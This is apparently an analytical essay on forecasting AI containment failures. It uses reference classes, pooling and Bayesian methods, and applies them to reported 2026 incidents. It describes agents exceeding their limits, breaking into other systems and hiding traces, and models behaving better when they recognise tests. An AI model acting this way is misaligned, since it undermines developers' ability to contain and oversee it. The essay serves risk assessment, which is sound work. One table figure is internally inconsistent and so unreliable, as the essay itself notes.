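Forecasters can build a track record on crossings, which they can't do on extinction. Someone who had predicted one break-in per thousand hacking runs would have expected 141 in Anthropic's first review, which found six. Forecasts of lasting operation take longer to test. If one forecaster puts the annual chance at 0.5% and another at 5%, it would take about 65 years without a case for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1, and the AI systems of that time would have little in common with today's.

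It is less clear that containment forecasts tend to be too high, because developers have reasons to prefer low estimates, while campaigners for regulation have reasons to prefer high ones. A regulator who wants to ban a test has to justify the ban publicly, but a developer deciding whether to add a second barrier has much less need to do so. The regulator can justify a ban more easily with a count of crossings and runs than with a probability of extinction.

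In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) agree with security practitioners that the incidents are primarily a security problem, and say that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. In effect, they put the milder failures in the class of ordinary security failures. They also admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The many routine lapses recorded in prisons and laboratories were a reason to be less confident.

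Kapoor and Narayanan also see the incidents as evidence that AI's dangers emerge gradually, since people discovered the agents' behaviour while the agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. If so, a rise in crossings might give some warning before any lasting operation. But the clumsiest agents, like the clumsiest spies, are the most likely to be caught.

### Reference class tennis

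Another complaint is that people choose whichever class supports what they already believe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this "reference class tennis" and gives three signs of it. The first is that many classes are available and each side has its favourite. The second is that the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from each other. The third is that the speaker cites the class to end the discussion, as if the outcome were bound to be the same.

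The first two signs are present in containment forecasting. Two prisoners resemble each other far more than either resembles an AI agent, and the same is true of two viruses. Only the third sign depends on how the forecaster behaves.

A single past case can strongly shape the conclusions people draw about a new incident. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's rogue agents are a normal accident* compares the Hugging Face intrusion to the Morris worm, a domestic accident that prompted institutions to prepare for deliberate attacks, and concludes that we should expect and even welcome such incidents. Someone who started instead from the influenza strain that human activity reintroduced in 1977 would be unlikely to welcome another incident, and neither case shows how often such incidents occur.

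Sceptics of extinction forecasts rely on reference classes too. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, groups AI with technologies such as electricity and the internet. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that they move too quickly from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the conclusion that AI is continuous with past technologies, and from there to calling it normal. Narayanan and Kapoor can consistently use the class to think about AI's effects on society while refusing to derive a probability of extinction from it, but they still have to defend their choice of class.

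Yudkowsky would rather discuss specific proposals and how they would work. One critic replied that this also puts AI in a reference class, the problems that people predict best by reasoning from details. The rejoinder was that this is like calling bald a hair colour, which is fair as a point about words. But reasoning from details has a track record that forecasters can check. If engineers have predicted the failures of their own sandboxes well, their next prediction deserves a lot of weight. In the formula for combining the inside and outside views, that record determines r, the weight on details.

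In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff finds the complaint about reference class tennis informative but not very damaging. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the spread of their rates indicates a reasonable range. Comparing classes also shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. Freitas-Groff wants to use reference classes to start a discussion rather than end it, which would avoid the third of Yudkowsky's signs.

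### Analogies and systematic classes

The researcher Matthew Barnett objects to most analogies in debates about AI risk, including many that support concern about it. One speaker compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but maul its owner as an adult. Barnett asks why the speaker didn't choose a golden retriever. Each comparison shows that an outcome is possible, but not that it is likely. Barnett thinks people pick the animal for the feeling it evokes, and that listeners are left with a detailed picture of AI that they have seen no evidence for.

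Barnett accepts analogies that explain an idea or illustrate what someone has in mind. A case can also be one member of a reference class, but Barnett considers it weak evidence until someone has searched for all the relevant cases, including those that evoke the wrong image. Even then, Barnett would prefer arguments about AI itself.

Critics replied that such arguments often rest on intuition too, because the systems don't exist yet. An analogy at least makes the speaker's assumptions clear. Others argued that reference classes are more systematic than single analogies and so harder to cherry-pick. They conceded that someone still has to choose the classes and their weights.

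That reply is right about bias within a class. If a forecaster counts all departures from English prisons, the many uneventful ones count as much as the famous ones. But the reply gives less protection against a biased choice of classes. Prisons, malware, laboratories and insiders are the obvious candidates, while a wider search might also consider animals that escape from zoos, fish that escape from farms, travellers who break quarantine and genetically modified crops that spread to neighbouring fields. Each case involves something confined that can get out, and the last three involve things that can multiply or spread.

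### A test of the method on extinction

Freitas-Groff's 2023 exercise uses many reference classes to estimate the chance that AI more capable than humans will cause human extinction, an event with no past cases. The table gives the estimates for a 50-year period. Product defects are only a stand-in, because a serious defect in a car or a drug is very different from an extinction.

| Reference class | Highest estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
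|---|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent species | 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Product defects | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| AI systems to date | 0.10% | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Other alleged extinction threats | 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| All classes, weighted | – | 3.75% | 0.03% |

The two overall averages differ by a factor of more than 100, mainly because very low estimates reduce the geometric mean much more than the other average. Freitas-Groff's estimates for extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes are interpreted and weighted. The weights are partly intuitive, and newly intelligent species get the most weight. At least one figure is wrong, since the geometric mean for AI systems is higher than the highest estimate in that class, which is impossible.

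The definition of a class can matter as much as its weight. About 67% of the genera of large animals died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only member of the class of newly intelligent species, that is the rate for the class. Other great apes caused no known extinctions, so the same fossil evidence gives 17% when averaged over the four genera of great apes, and 0.9% when averaged over all 72 genera of primates.

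Narayanan and Kapoor reject animal extinctions as evidence about losing control of advanced AI. Freitas-Groff replies to this kind of objection that most arguments about AI risk are about intelligence, so they should also apply to intelligent animals. Apes can be used to test the idea that a more intelligent agent will naturally take resources from others, but they tell us much less about worries that come from how developers train AI systems.

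For inventions, Freitas-Groff had to estimate a probability from zero extinctions, just as a forecaster of lasting operation has to work from zero cases. The method starts from a prior worth half an extinction in one trial. After n harmless cases, the estimate is

0.5 / (n + 1)

If the 19 or so known AI crossings were independent and none led to lasting operation, a Jeffreys prior would put the chance that the next one does at 2.5%. A prior that treats every probability as equally likely would put it at 1 / (n + 2), or 4.8%, where n is the number of crossings. The estimates differ only because the priors do. A sceptic could reasonably start with a much lower probability than either prior assumes.

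A range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is useful if the decision would be the same throughout it. The whole range supports a precaution that is worth taking at any risk above 1 in 100,000, but it doesn't settle whether to take one that is worthwhile only above 1%. People can also use the range to see where they disagree, because someone with a high estimate probably puts more trust in the comparison with species. A government can't use it to determine whether the risk is 4% or 0.04%.

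Published rates of AI crossings span an even wider range than Freitas-Groff's, but a forecaster can remove much of the spread by specifying the severity level, the kind of run and the state of the boundary. A more precise question would do little to narrow Freitas-Groff's range, because no one has observed the event.

### Guarding against selective choice

Even honestly estimated rates can produce a misleading forecast if the forecaster chooses among them after seeing them. Suppose five classes each provide an estimate of the same true rate, with independent errors that are typically a factor of ten in either direction. Someone who always picks the highest estimate will typically overshoot by a factor of about 15, and someone who always picks the lowest will undershoot by as much, so their forecasts will typically differ by a factor of about 200.

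The main safeguard is to choose the classes before looking up their rates. The forecaster writes down the question, the candidate classes, the six judgements of fit and the provisional weights, and dates the document. Fouchier narrowed the laboratory class after others had published the average rate. The timing gave readers a reason for suspicion, though the narrower class may still have been right.

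Forecasters can seldom judge a class's fit without knowing anything about its rate, since most already know that prison breaks are rare and that NotPetya was costly. They can ask someone else to judge the fit from descriptions that leave out the rates. If they add a class later, they can report the forecast with and without it.

Bouke's audit of AI incidents offers a practical model. Bouke followed a written search protocol, fixed the questions in advance, and stopped searching after two consecutive rounds found nothing new. Bouke also recorded the reason for each exclusion. For the evaluations, a script applied the rules for judging what the published data could support, so nobody could adjust a verdict by hand. Bouke then recounted the main results, resolving every ambiguous answer first one way and then the other, and the conclusions held.

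These precautions still leave room for judgement. Bouke acknowledges that the stopping rule depends on the order of the searches, and that the audit's questions favour what its own model needs. The six questions of fit have the same weakness, because a forecaster who thinks culture matters more than copying would ask different ones and might rank the classes differently.

Forecasters should also report every class they considered, including those whose rates don't support their conclusion. Otherwise, if five classes agree, a reader can't tell whether they were the only ones considered or were picked from twenty because they agreed. The list should separate classes that fit badly from those with no usable data. Accidental leaks by employees, for example, might fit AI misconfigurations very well. If counts of such leaks are scarce, forecasters should collect more rather than assume that the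 leaks are rare.

A forecaster has to exclude a class because of its features, not its base rate. Worms released to spread without limit can be excluded because they have no boundary to cross, regardless of how much damage they did. Each reason also has to be applied consistently, so a forecaster who excludes zoo animals because they can't copy themselves would have to exclude prisoners as well.

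## Combining the classes into one forecast

A forecaster who chooses classes fairly will still have several numbers, and a decision usually requires a single one. There are four methods for combining them, and a good forecast may use more than one method. The examples use invented inputs unless a source is cited.

### Pooling the probabilities

Pooling merges several probability estimates into one. Suppose four classes give the following yearly chances of a crossing at one developer: 0.05% from insiders, 0.2% from laboratories, 5% from prisons and 30% from AI's own record. The simplest way to pool them is the arithmetic mean:

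(0.05% + 0.2% + 5% + 30%) / 4 ≈ 8.8%

The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The forecaster turns each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), and calculates

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

The four odds are about 0.0005, 0.002, 0.053 and 0.43. Their geometric mean is 0.012, or a probability of 1.2%. The forecast from the same four estimates can therefore differ by a factor of seven, depending on how they are combined.

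The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one of the classes describes the new case and each is equally likely to be that one. The geometric mean makes more sense if every class is a noisy measurement of the same rate, with errors as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, because such errors tend to cancel when the rates are multiplied. Prisons and laboratories represent different ways confinement can work, not noisy measurements of one rate, so the arithmetic mean is usually the better default. The geometric mean is better suited to combining estimates from several forecasters who have studied the same evidence.

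The main weakness of both methods is that a single estimate can dominate the result. If the insider figure were 0.0001% instead of 0.05%, the geometric mean would fall from 1.2% to 0.26%, while the arithmetic mean would barely change. If the AI figure were 60% instead of 30%, the arithmetic mean would rise to 16% and the geometric mean only to 1.6%. Forecasters should therefore check the lowest estimate most carefully when they use the geometric mean, and the highest when they use the arithmetic mean.

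If one of the four classes is right and nobody knows which, the forecaster should calculate the ten-year chance for each class and then average the results, which gives 35%. Treating the pooled 8.8% as an independent chance in each of the ten years would give 60%. That is too high because each year without a crossing makes the 30% class less credible. After one such year, the pooled chance for the next year falls to 7.1%.

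### Weighting by similarity

Equal weights ignore everything the forecaster knows about fit. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2006), in *Empirical Similarity*, studied predictions that give more weight to more similar cases:

forecast = (s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

where y is the outcome of a past case and s is its similarity to the new one. They proved that anyone whose predictions meet certain consistency conditions must be using an average of this kind, whether or not they know it. The conditions don't determine how to measure similarity. Gilboa and colleagues therefore proposed estimating it from the data, by finding the measure that would have predicted the past cases best.

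A forecaster could base the weights on the ratings of fit. For a crossing, the questions that matter most are probably whether the confined thing seeks a way out, how its barriers work and whether the rate is stable. Suppose a close fit on a question earns no mismatch points, a partial fit one and a poor fit two. If d is a class's total, its similarity could be

s = e^(−w × d)

where w determines how quickly the weight falls as the mismatch grows. The table applies this to the four estimates.

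| Class | Yearly chance | Mismatch points | Weight if w = 0 | Weight if w = 0.5 | Weight if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 0.05% | 3 | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Laboratories | 0.2% | 5 | 25% | 7% | 1% |
| Prisons | 5% | 3 | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| AI's own record | 30% | 1 | 25% | 53% | 78% |
| **Forecast** | | | **8.8%** | **17%** | **24%** |

The main weakness is that nobody knows w. Four classes are too few to estimate it, and a more realistic model would need a separate w for each question. Forecasters therefore have to set the weights between AI and prisons by judgement, and the formula only makes that judgement explicit.

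Developers could estimate similarity weights among their own test environments by predicting the rate of attempts in each environment from the rates in the others. This would also help them find out which features matter, such as the supplier, the network settings or whether the task is possible. The weights would help them decide how much to rely on last month's tests when forecasting the results of next month's.

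The original method also weights individual cases rather than classes. Ten thousand prison records with a similarity of 0.001 each would count as much as ten perfectly similar AI cases. A forecaster who doesn't want the class with the most records to dominate the forecast should weight class averages, as in the table.

### Updating on AI's own record

Pooling and similarity weights treat AI's own record as one class among several. Bayesian updating gives it a separate role: the other classes supply a starting estimate, called a prior, and AI incidents then revise it. For a rate of incidents, a convenient prior is the gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a shape α and a rate β, and a mean of α / β. After k incidents in t developer-years, the updated mean is

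(α + k) / (β + t)

Suppose the other classes suggest 0.05 incidents per developer-year, and AI developers then have 4 incidents in 5 developer-years.

| Prior | Shape | Rate | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Strong | 5 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.086 |

The observed data alone would give a rate of 0.8. The parameter β acts as the number of developer-years of earlier evidence, so the weak prior counts as 10 developer-years and the strong prior as 100, compared with 5 of real data. Although both priors have the same mean, the resulting estimates differ by a factor of 3.5.

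The classes disagree, which is a reason to choose the weak prior. The strong prior puts 90% probability on a true rate between about 0.02 and 0.09, a factor of less than five. The weak prior's 90% range runs from 0.0002 to 0.19, a factor of about a thousand. The four estimates in the pooling example span a factor of 600, so only the weak prior is wide enough to reflect that disagreement. A strong prior would be justified only if several well-fitting classes had similar rates.

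Forecasters can also check how likely the data were under each prior. The chance of four or more incidents in five developer-years was about 1 in 3,000 under the strong prior and about 1 in 250 under the weak prior. That both chances were so small suggests that the priors' mean of 0.05 was too low.

The method's main weakness is that it assumes incidents occur independently. If the four incidents had a single cause and the forecaster counted them as one, the updated means would be 0.10 and 0.057. With the weak prior, deciding what counts as one incident matters almost as much as choosing the strength of the prior.

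### Splitting the failure into steps

The fourth method divides a failure into steps and takes the probability of each step from the class that measures it best. Bouke writes the chance that one step of an agent's run has an effect outside the permitted scope as

e = a × b

where a is the chance that the agent tries something outside its scope at that step, and b is the chance that the boundary lets the action through. An attempt counts whatever the agent intended, so wandering through an open boundary is an attempt with b close to 1. The formula therefore covers both terms of c = a × s + m, although it applies to a step rather than a whole run.

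In an experiment that Bouke cites, researchers varied whether the limits on an agent had been weakened and whether it had an opportunity to do something unsafe. Agents lost control in 55% of runs when both conditions held, and in no more than about 9% of runs under any other combination.

e can be low even when a is high. In one study of 840 runs, agents made no successful unauthorised tool calls at either low or high reasoning settings. Yet in OpenAI's evaluation, the share of agents using the improvised message board rose from about zero at the three lowest reasoning settings to about 7% at the highest. Bouke suggests the results are compatible, because the first study's environment blocked every prohibited call. This made b zero, so the study could not have found a violation no matter how often agents tried.

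The formula can also help a developer choose among precautions. Suppose the 0.5% chance of a crossing per step in the earlier example comes from a = 5% and b = 10%. The chance of a crossing over 100 steps was about 10%. Halving a, halving b, doubling the chance that the agent finishes or gives up, or stopping every run after 13 steps would each reduce it to about 5%. These figures assume that the chances stay constant, but an agent that knows it is running out of steps may behave differently.

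For more severe failures, the forecaster adds further steps. Suppose a developer makes 50,000 runs a year, one run in 1,000 includes an attempt, and one attempt in 50 succeeds, which gives one crossing a year. If one crossing in 100 puts a working copy of the model on outside computers, and people fail to recover one copy in ten, the expected number of lasting operations is

50,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/50 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 0.001 a year

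Tests of AI agents can supply the first two fractions. The third is a guess because no reference class measures it well. The last is close to the share of American prison escapees who were still free after a year, which may be too low for software.

A bioterrorism study offers a precedent for using reference classes from other domains to estimate single steps. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by the research organisation GovAI, examines what the results of AI capability tests imply for the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. Its model has six parameters, from the number of people with relevant training to the number of deaths. Where a step had no historical cases, Righetti combined reference classes from other domains with case studies, interviews and a forecasting survey.

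Righetti put the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% without further help from AI, and at about 1% if AI systems passed certain capability thresholds and nobody took precautions. The 90% interval for the lower figure runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a factor of 70. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewers filled in the parameters of Righetti's own model, so their estimates would leave out any step the model leaves out.

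The main weakness of splitting is that errors multiply. If each of the four fractions in the example could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of about nine if the errors are independent, or 81 if they all go in the same direction. Righetti notes that experts can reach very different conclusions even with similar models, citing Fouchier's and Klotz's estimates of laboratory escapes.

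The steps also depend on each other. Bouke warns that a × b does not cleanly separate the agent from its environment, because agents react to what they find and choose which barriers to test. Multiplying an attempt rate from an open environment by the strength of a sealed one could give the wrong answer, since an agent that meets a barrier may give up or try ten more times.

### One forecast worked through

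Suppose a developer plans 100,000 hacking tests similar to those in Anthropic's first review, which found three incidents in 141,006 runs. The expected number of incidents is

100,000 × 3 / 141,006 ≈ 2.1

and the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−2.1) ≈ 88%

Three incidents are a small sample, so the estimated rate is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval implies 0.4 to 6.2 expected incidents, or a 36% to 99.8% chance of at least one. Averaging over this uncertainty with a very weak gamma prior gives an 85% chance, which is close to the headline figure.

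The assumption of independence matters more. Anthropic's three incidents shared a cause, the misunderstanding about internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the four incidents known by September as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. If incidents tend to come in groups of three from a shared misconfiguration, the developer should expect fewer but larger clusters than if incidents were independent.

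Copies of one model create a similar dependence. Suppose the next model is equally likely to cause incidents at twice the recorded rate or not at all. All 100,000 of the developer's tests would then share whichever rate that model has.

| Assumption | Expected incidents | Chance of at least one | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents are independent | 2.1 | 88% | 2% |
| Incidents come in threes | 2.1 | 51% | 16% |
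| The model has twice the rate or none | 2.1 | 49% | 13% |
| Both kinds of dependence | 2.1 | 38% | 21% |

All four rows have the same average, but across them the chance of at least one incident falls by more than half and the chance of six or more rises tenfold. A developer that would stop testing after any incident may find the lower chance of having one reassuring, but a developer that has to notify victims and repair damage should prepare for a year with six or more.

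The second row also rests on a single event, the one shared misconfiguration in Anthropic's first review. With only one event, the 95% interval for the chance of at least one incident would run from 2% to 98%.

Bouke gives general limits for this problem. If each of N runs has a chance F of a crossing and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one crossing is 1 − (1 − F)^N. If the runs may depend on each other in any way, the chance could be as low as F, if they all fail together, or as high as N × F (capped at 100%), if no two fail together. For 100,000 runs at Anthropic's rate, those limits are 0.002% and 100%. The rate alone therefore barely narrows the chance of at least one incident, and the forecaster has to find out what the runs have in common.

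Bouke also points out that cutting communication between agents does not make them independent. They may still share an environment, a difficult task or the same underlying model. The developer can reduce this dependence by using environments from several suppliers and checking each one separately, which would also make the developer's record more informative.

### Severity levels with no recorded event

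No known crossing has led to lasting operation beyond the developer's control, so the 95% upper limit used earlier for viral infections in laboratories applies here too. This limit, known as the rule of three, is 3 / n after n independent trials without an event.

The limit depends heavily on which trials the forecaster counts. There was no lasting operation in the 141,006 runs of Anthropic's first review, which gives an upper limit of 1 in 47,000 per run. The chance of at least one in 100,000 runs could therefore still be as high as 88%. There were also none in the 481 million transcripts of the later search, which gives an upper limit of 1 in 160 million per transcript, or a chance of at most about 0.06% in 100,000 transcripts. But an escape was far less likely in most of those transcripts than in hacking tests, so they do little to lower the limit for such tests.

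The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed the event. If the developer detects only a share d of such events, the limit becomes

3 / (n × d)

With a detection rate of one in ten, the limit is ten times as high.

Below the upper limit, the data do not show which value is more likely, so the estimate depends on the forecaster's prior. Suppose one forecaster starts by estimating that 10% of crossings lead to lasting operation, another starts at 0.1%, and each gives that estimate as much weight as ten observed crossings.

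| Evidence | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 19 crossings, no lasting operation | 3.4% | 0.034% | 100 |
| 1,000 crossings, no lasting operation | 0.1% | 0.001% | 100 |
| 20 crossings, one lasting operation | 6.7% | 3.4% | 2 |

Harmless crossings lower both forecasters' estimates but never bring them closer together. A single case of lasting operation would remove nearly all of the disagreement. Until one occurs, the forecasters disagree only because of their prior beliefs, which can come only from analogies or theory. The analogies therefore have the most influence on forecasts for the severity level they fit worst.

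Another way to estimate the frequency of severe events is to extrapolate from milder ones. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* lists events since 1500 that killed a large share of the world's population within a decade. Those that killed at least 1% occurred about once every 50 years, and those that killed at least 10% about once every 500. A tenfold increase in severity therefore meant roughly a tenfold drop in frequency.

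The pattern did not hold for milder events. Those that killed at least 0.1% of the population occurred about 0.08 times a year, while the pattern predicts 0.2. Extrapolating from these milder events would therefore have underestimated the frequency of severe ones by a factor of 2.5. Old records probably omit many smaller disasters, which would produce this error. AI developers may also miss many harmless crossings, so extrapolating from a count of known crossings could make lasting operation look rarer than it is.

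Extrapolating from minor failures to severe ones is also risky for AI because the severe ones can be a different kind of event. A famine that kills ten times as many people is the same kind of event, but to keep operating outside containment, a model must take steps that an ordinary boundary crossing doesn't require, such as copying its weights and finding somewhere to run them. The rate of lasting escapes could be far below the trend if models have no reason to take those steps, and could rise quickly if they acquire one.

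### How old rates expire

All four methods assume that the past cases still describe the present. AI systems and their barriers change quickly, so a forecaster should give recent runs more weight. One way is to halve the weight of evidence after a fixed time:

rate = (weighted number of incidents) / (weighted number of runs)

Suppose a developer had one incident in 60,000 runs a year ago and three in 40,000 runs this month. Weighting all runs equally gives 4 incidents per 100,000 runs. With a half-life of six months, the older runs have a quarter of their original weight, and the rate rises to 5.9. But this also shrinks the effective sample from 100,000 runs to 55,000. A developer that has just replaced both its model and its sandbox may have almost no relevant data of its own.

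A rate can also stay level while both of its parts change. If agents try twice as often each year and barriers let through half as large a share of attempts, e = a × b remains the same. If the developer then stopped improving its barriers, the rate would double every year, and the earlier totals would have given no warning. Developers can anticipate this if they record blocked attempts, because they can then track a and b separately.

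The evidence is mixed on whether containment failures are becoming more or less likely. Anthropic found that biased reasoning, one of the faults behind its incidents, had generally declined across its released models, and newer models also did better in its simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. But Anthropic also says that monitoring becomes harder as models advance, so it could detect a smaller share of failures even as the number of attempts falls. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in capabilities and propensities with scale as one limitation of its assessment.

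### How forecasts and risk ratings have fared

A common way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone had asked in January 2026 whether a leading developer would disclose by the end of July that its model had broken into another organisation's systems. The answer was yes, so a forecast of 2% would have scored 0.96, one of 50% would have scored 0.25, and one of 90% would have scored 0.01.

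The main assessments published before July 2026 are hard to score in this way because they used words rather than probabilities. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low.

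None of the incidents of 2026 was a catastrophe, so they don't refute those ratings, but they don't confirm them either. If "very low" means a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per year and "low" means 1%, nine months without a catastrophe would favour the first figure over the second by a factor of only 1.007.

The arguments behind the ratings are easier to test. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. The later incidents supported this doubt, though for a somewhat different reason. Anthropic admitted in September that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted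 scope.

The assessment closest to a forecast of AI escape is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came from a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined the risk of rogue deployments, in which AI agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission. In its progress report of June 2026, METR (2026) judged that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. Incidents disclosed from July onwards, in which agents knowingly exceeded their limits, supported part of this judgement, but no rogue deployment of the kind METR described has come to light. Because "plausibly" is compatible with almost any outcome, METR deserves credit for pointing in the right direction but not for an accurate forecast.

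Base rates from other classes can be tested in hindsight against Anthropic's first 141,006 runs. The table shows how many incidents three of these rates would have predicted, if one run counts as one prison escort journey, one release from prison or one working day of an employee with a security clearance.

| Borrowed rate | Expected incidents |
|---|---|
| Escapes from prison escorts, per journey | 2.6 |
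| Known releases in error, per release | 240 |
| Known espionage, per working day | 0.0002 |
| **Anthropic's review found** | **3** |

The escort rate comes very close, but probably by luck. Prisoners on escort escaped from guards, while Claude went through a boundary that people had left open. Releases in error have a more similar cause, but the forecast from that class was too high by a factor of 80. Nobody published these predictions in advance, and anyone who now adopted the escort rate because it matched would be choosing a class by its result. Pooling the three expected counts would have given a forecast that was too low by a factor of 6 with the geometric mean (0.5) and too high by a factor of 27 with the arithmetic mean (81).

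After the disclosures of July 2026, Anthropic raised its published rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings. Its risk report of August 14 rated the risk as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The risk report covered only the period to July 15, a week before Anthropic began the review that found its incidents, so the change is not a clear example of an assessor updating on them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic's individual claims still implied a very low risk, and that it chose "low" because it had become less certain.

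Mowshowitz accepts the lower confidence but questions Anthropic's argument that it would notice dangerous behaviour, because Anthropic found the open internet access only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. Mowshowitz overstates the case by treating all 141,006 runs as having had open access, when Anthropic counted runs in which access was possible. The objection still holds because a detection lag of several months is direct evidence about d.

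In October, METR staff Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the same rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

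Their reasoning matters more for a forecast than their agreement. Risk that is low because safeguards are strong may stay low as long as the safeguards last, but risk that is low because models have limited capabilities stops being low as they improve. Other METR work suggests this may happen soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November with much more access to internal data, again found that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

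Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent and says it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the coming months. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify or disprove, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. On this view, ratings of "low" and "very low" are judgements that outsiders can't check. Anthropic could make its next rating easier to score by adding a probability for each severity level over the following six months.
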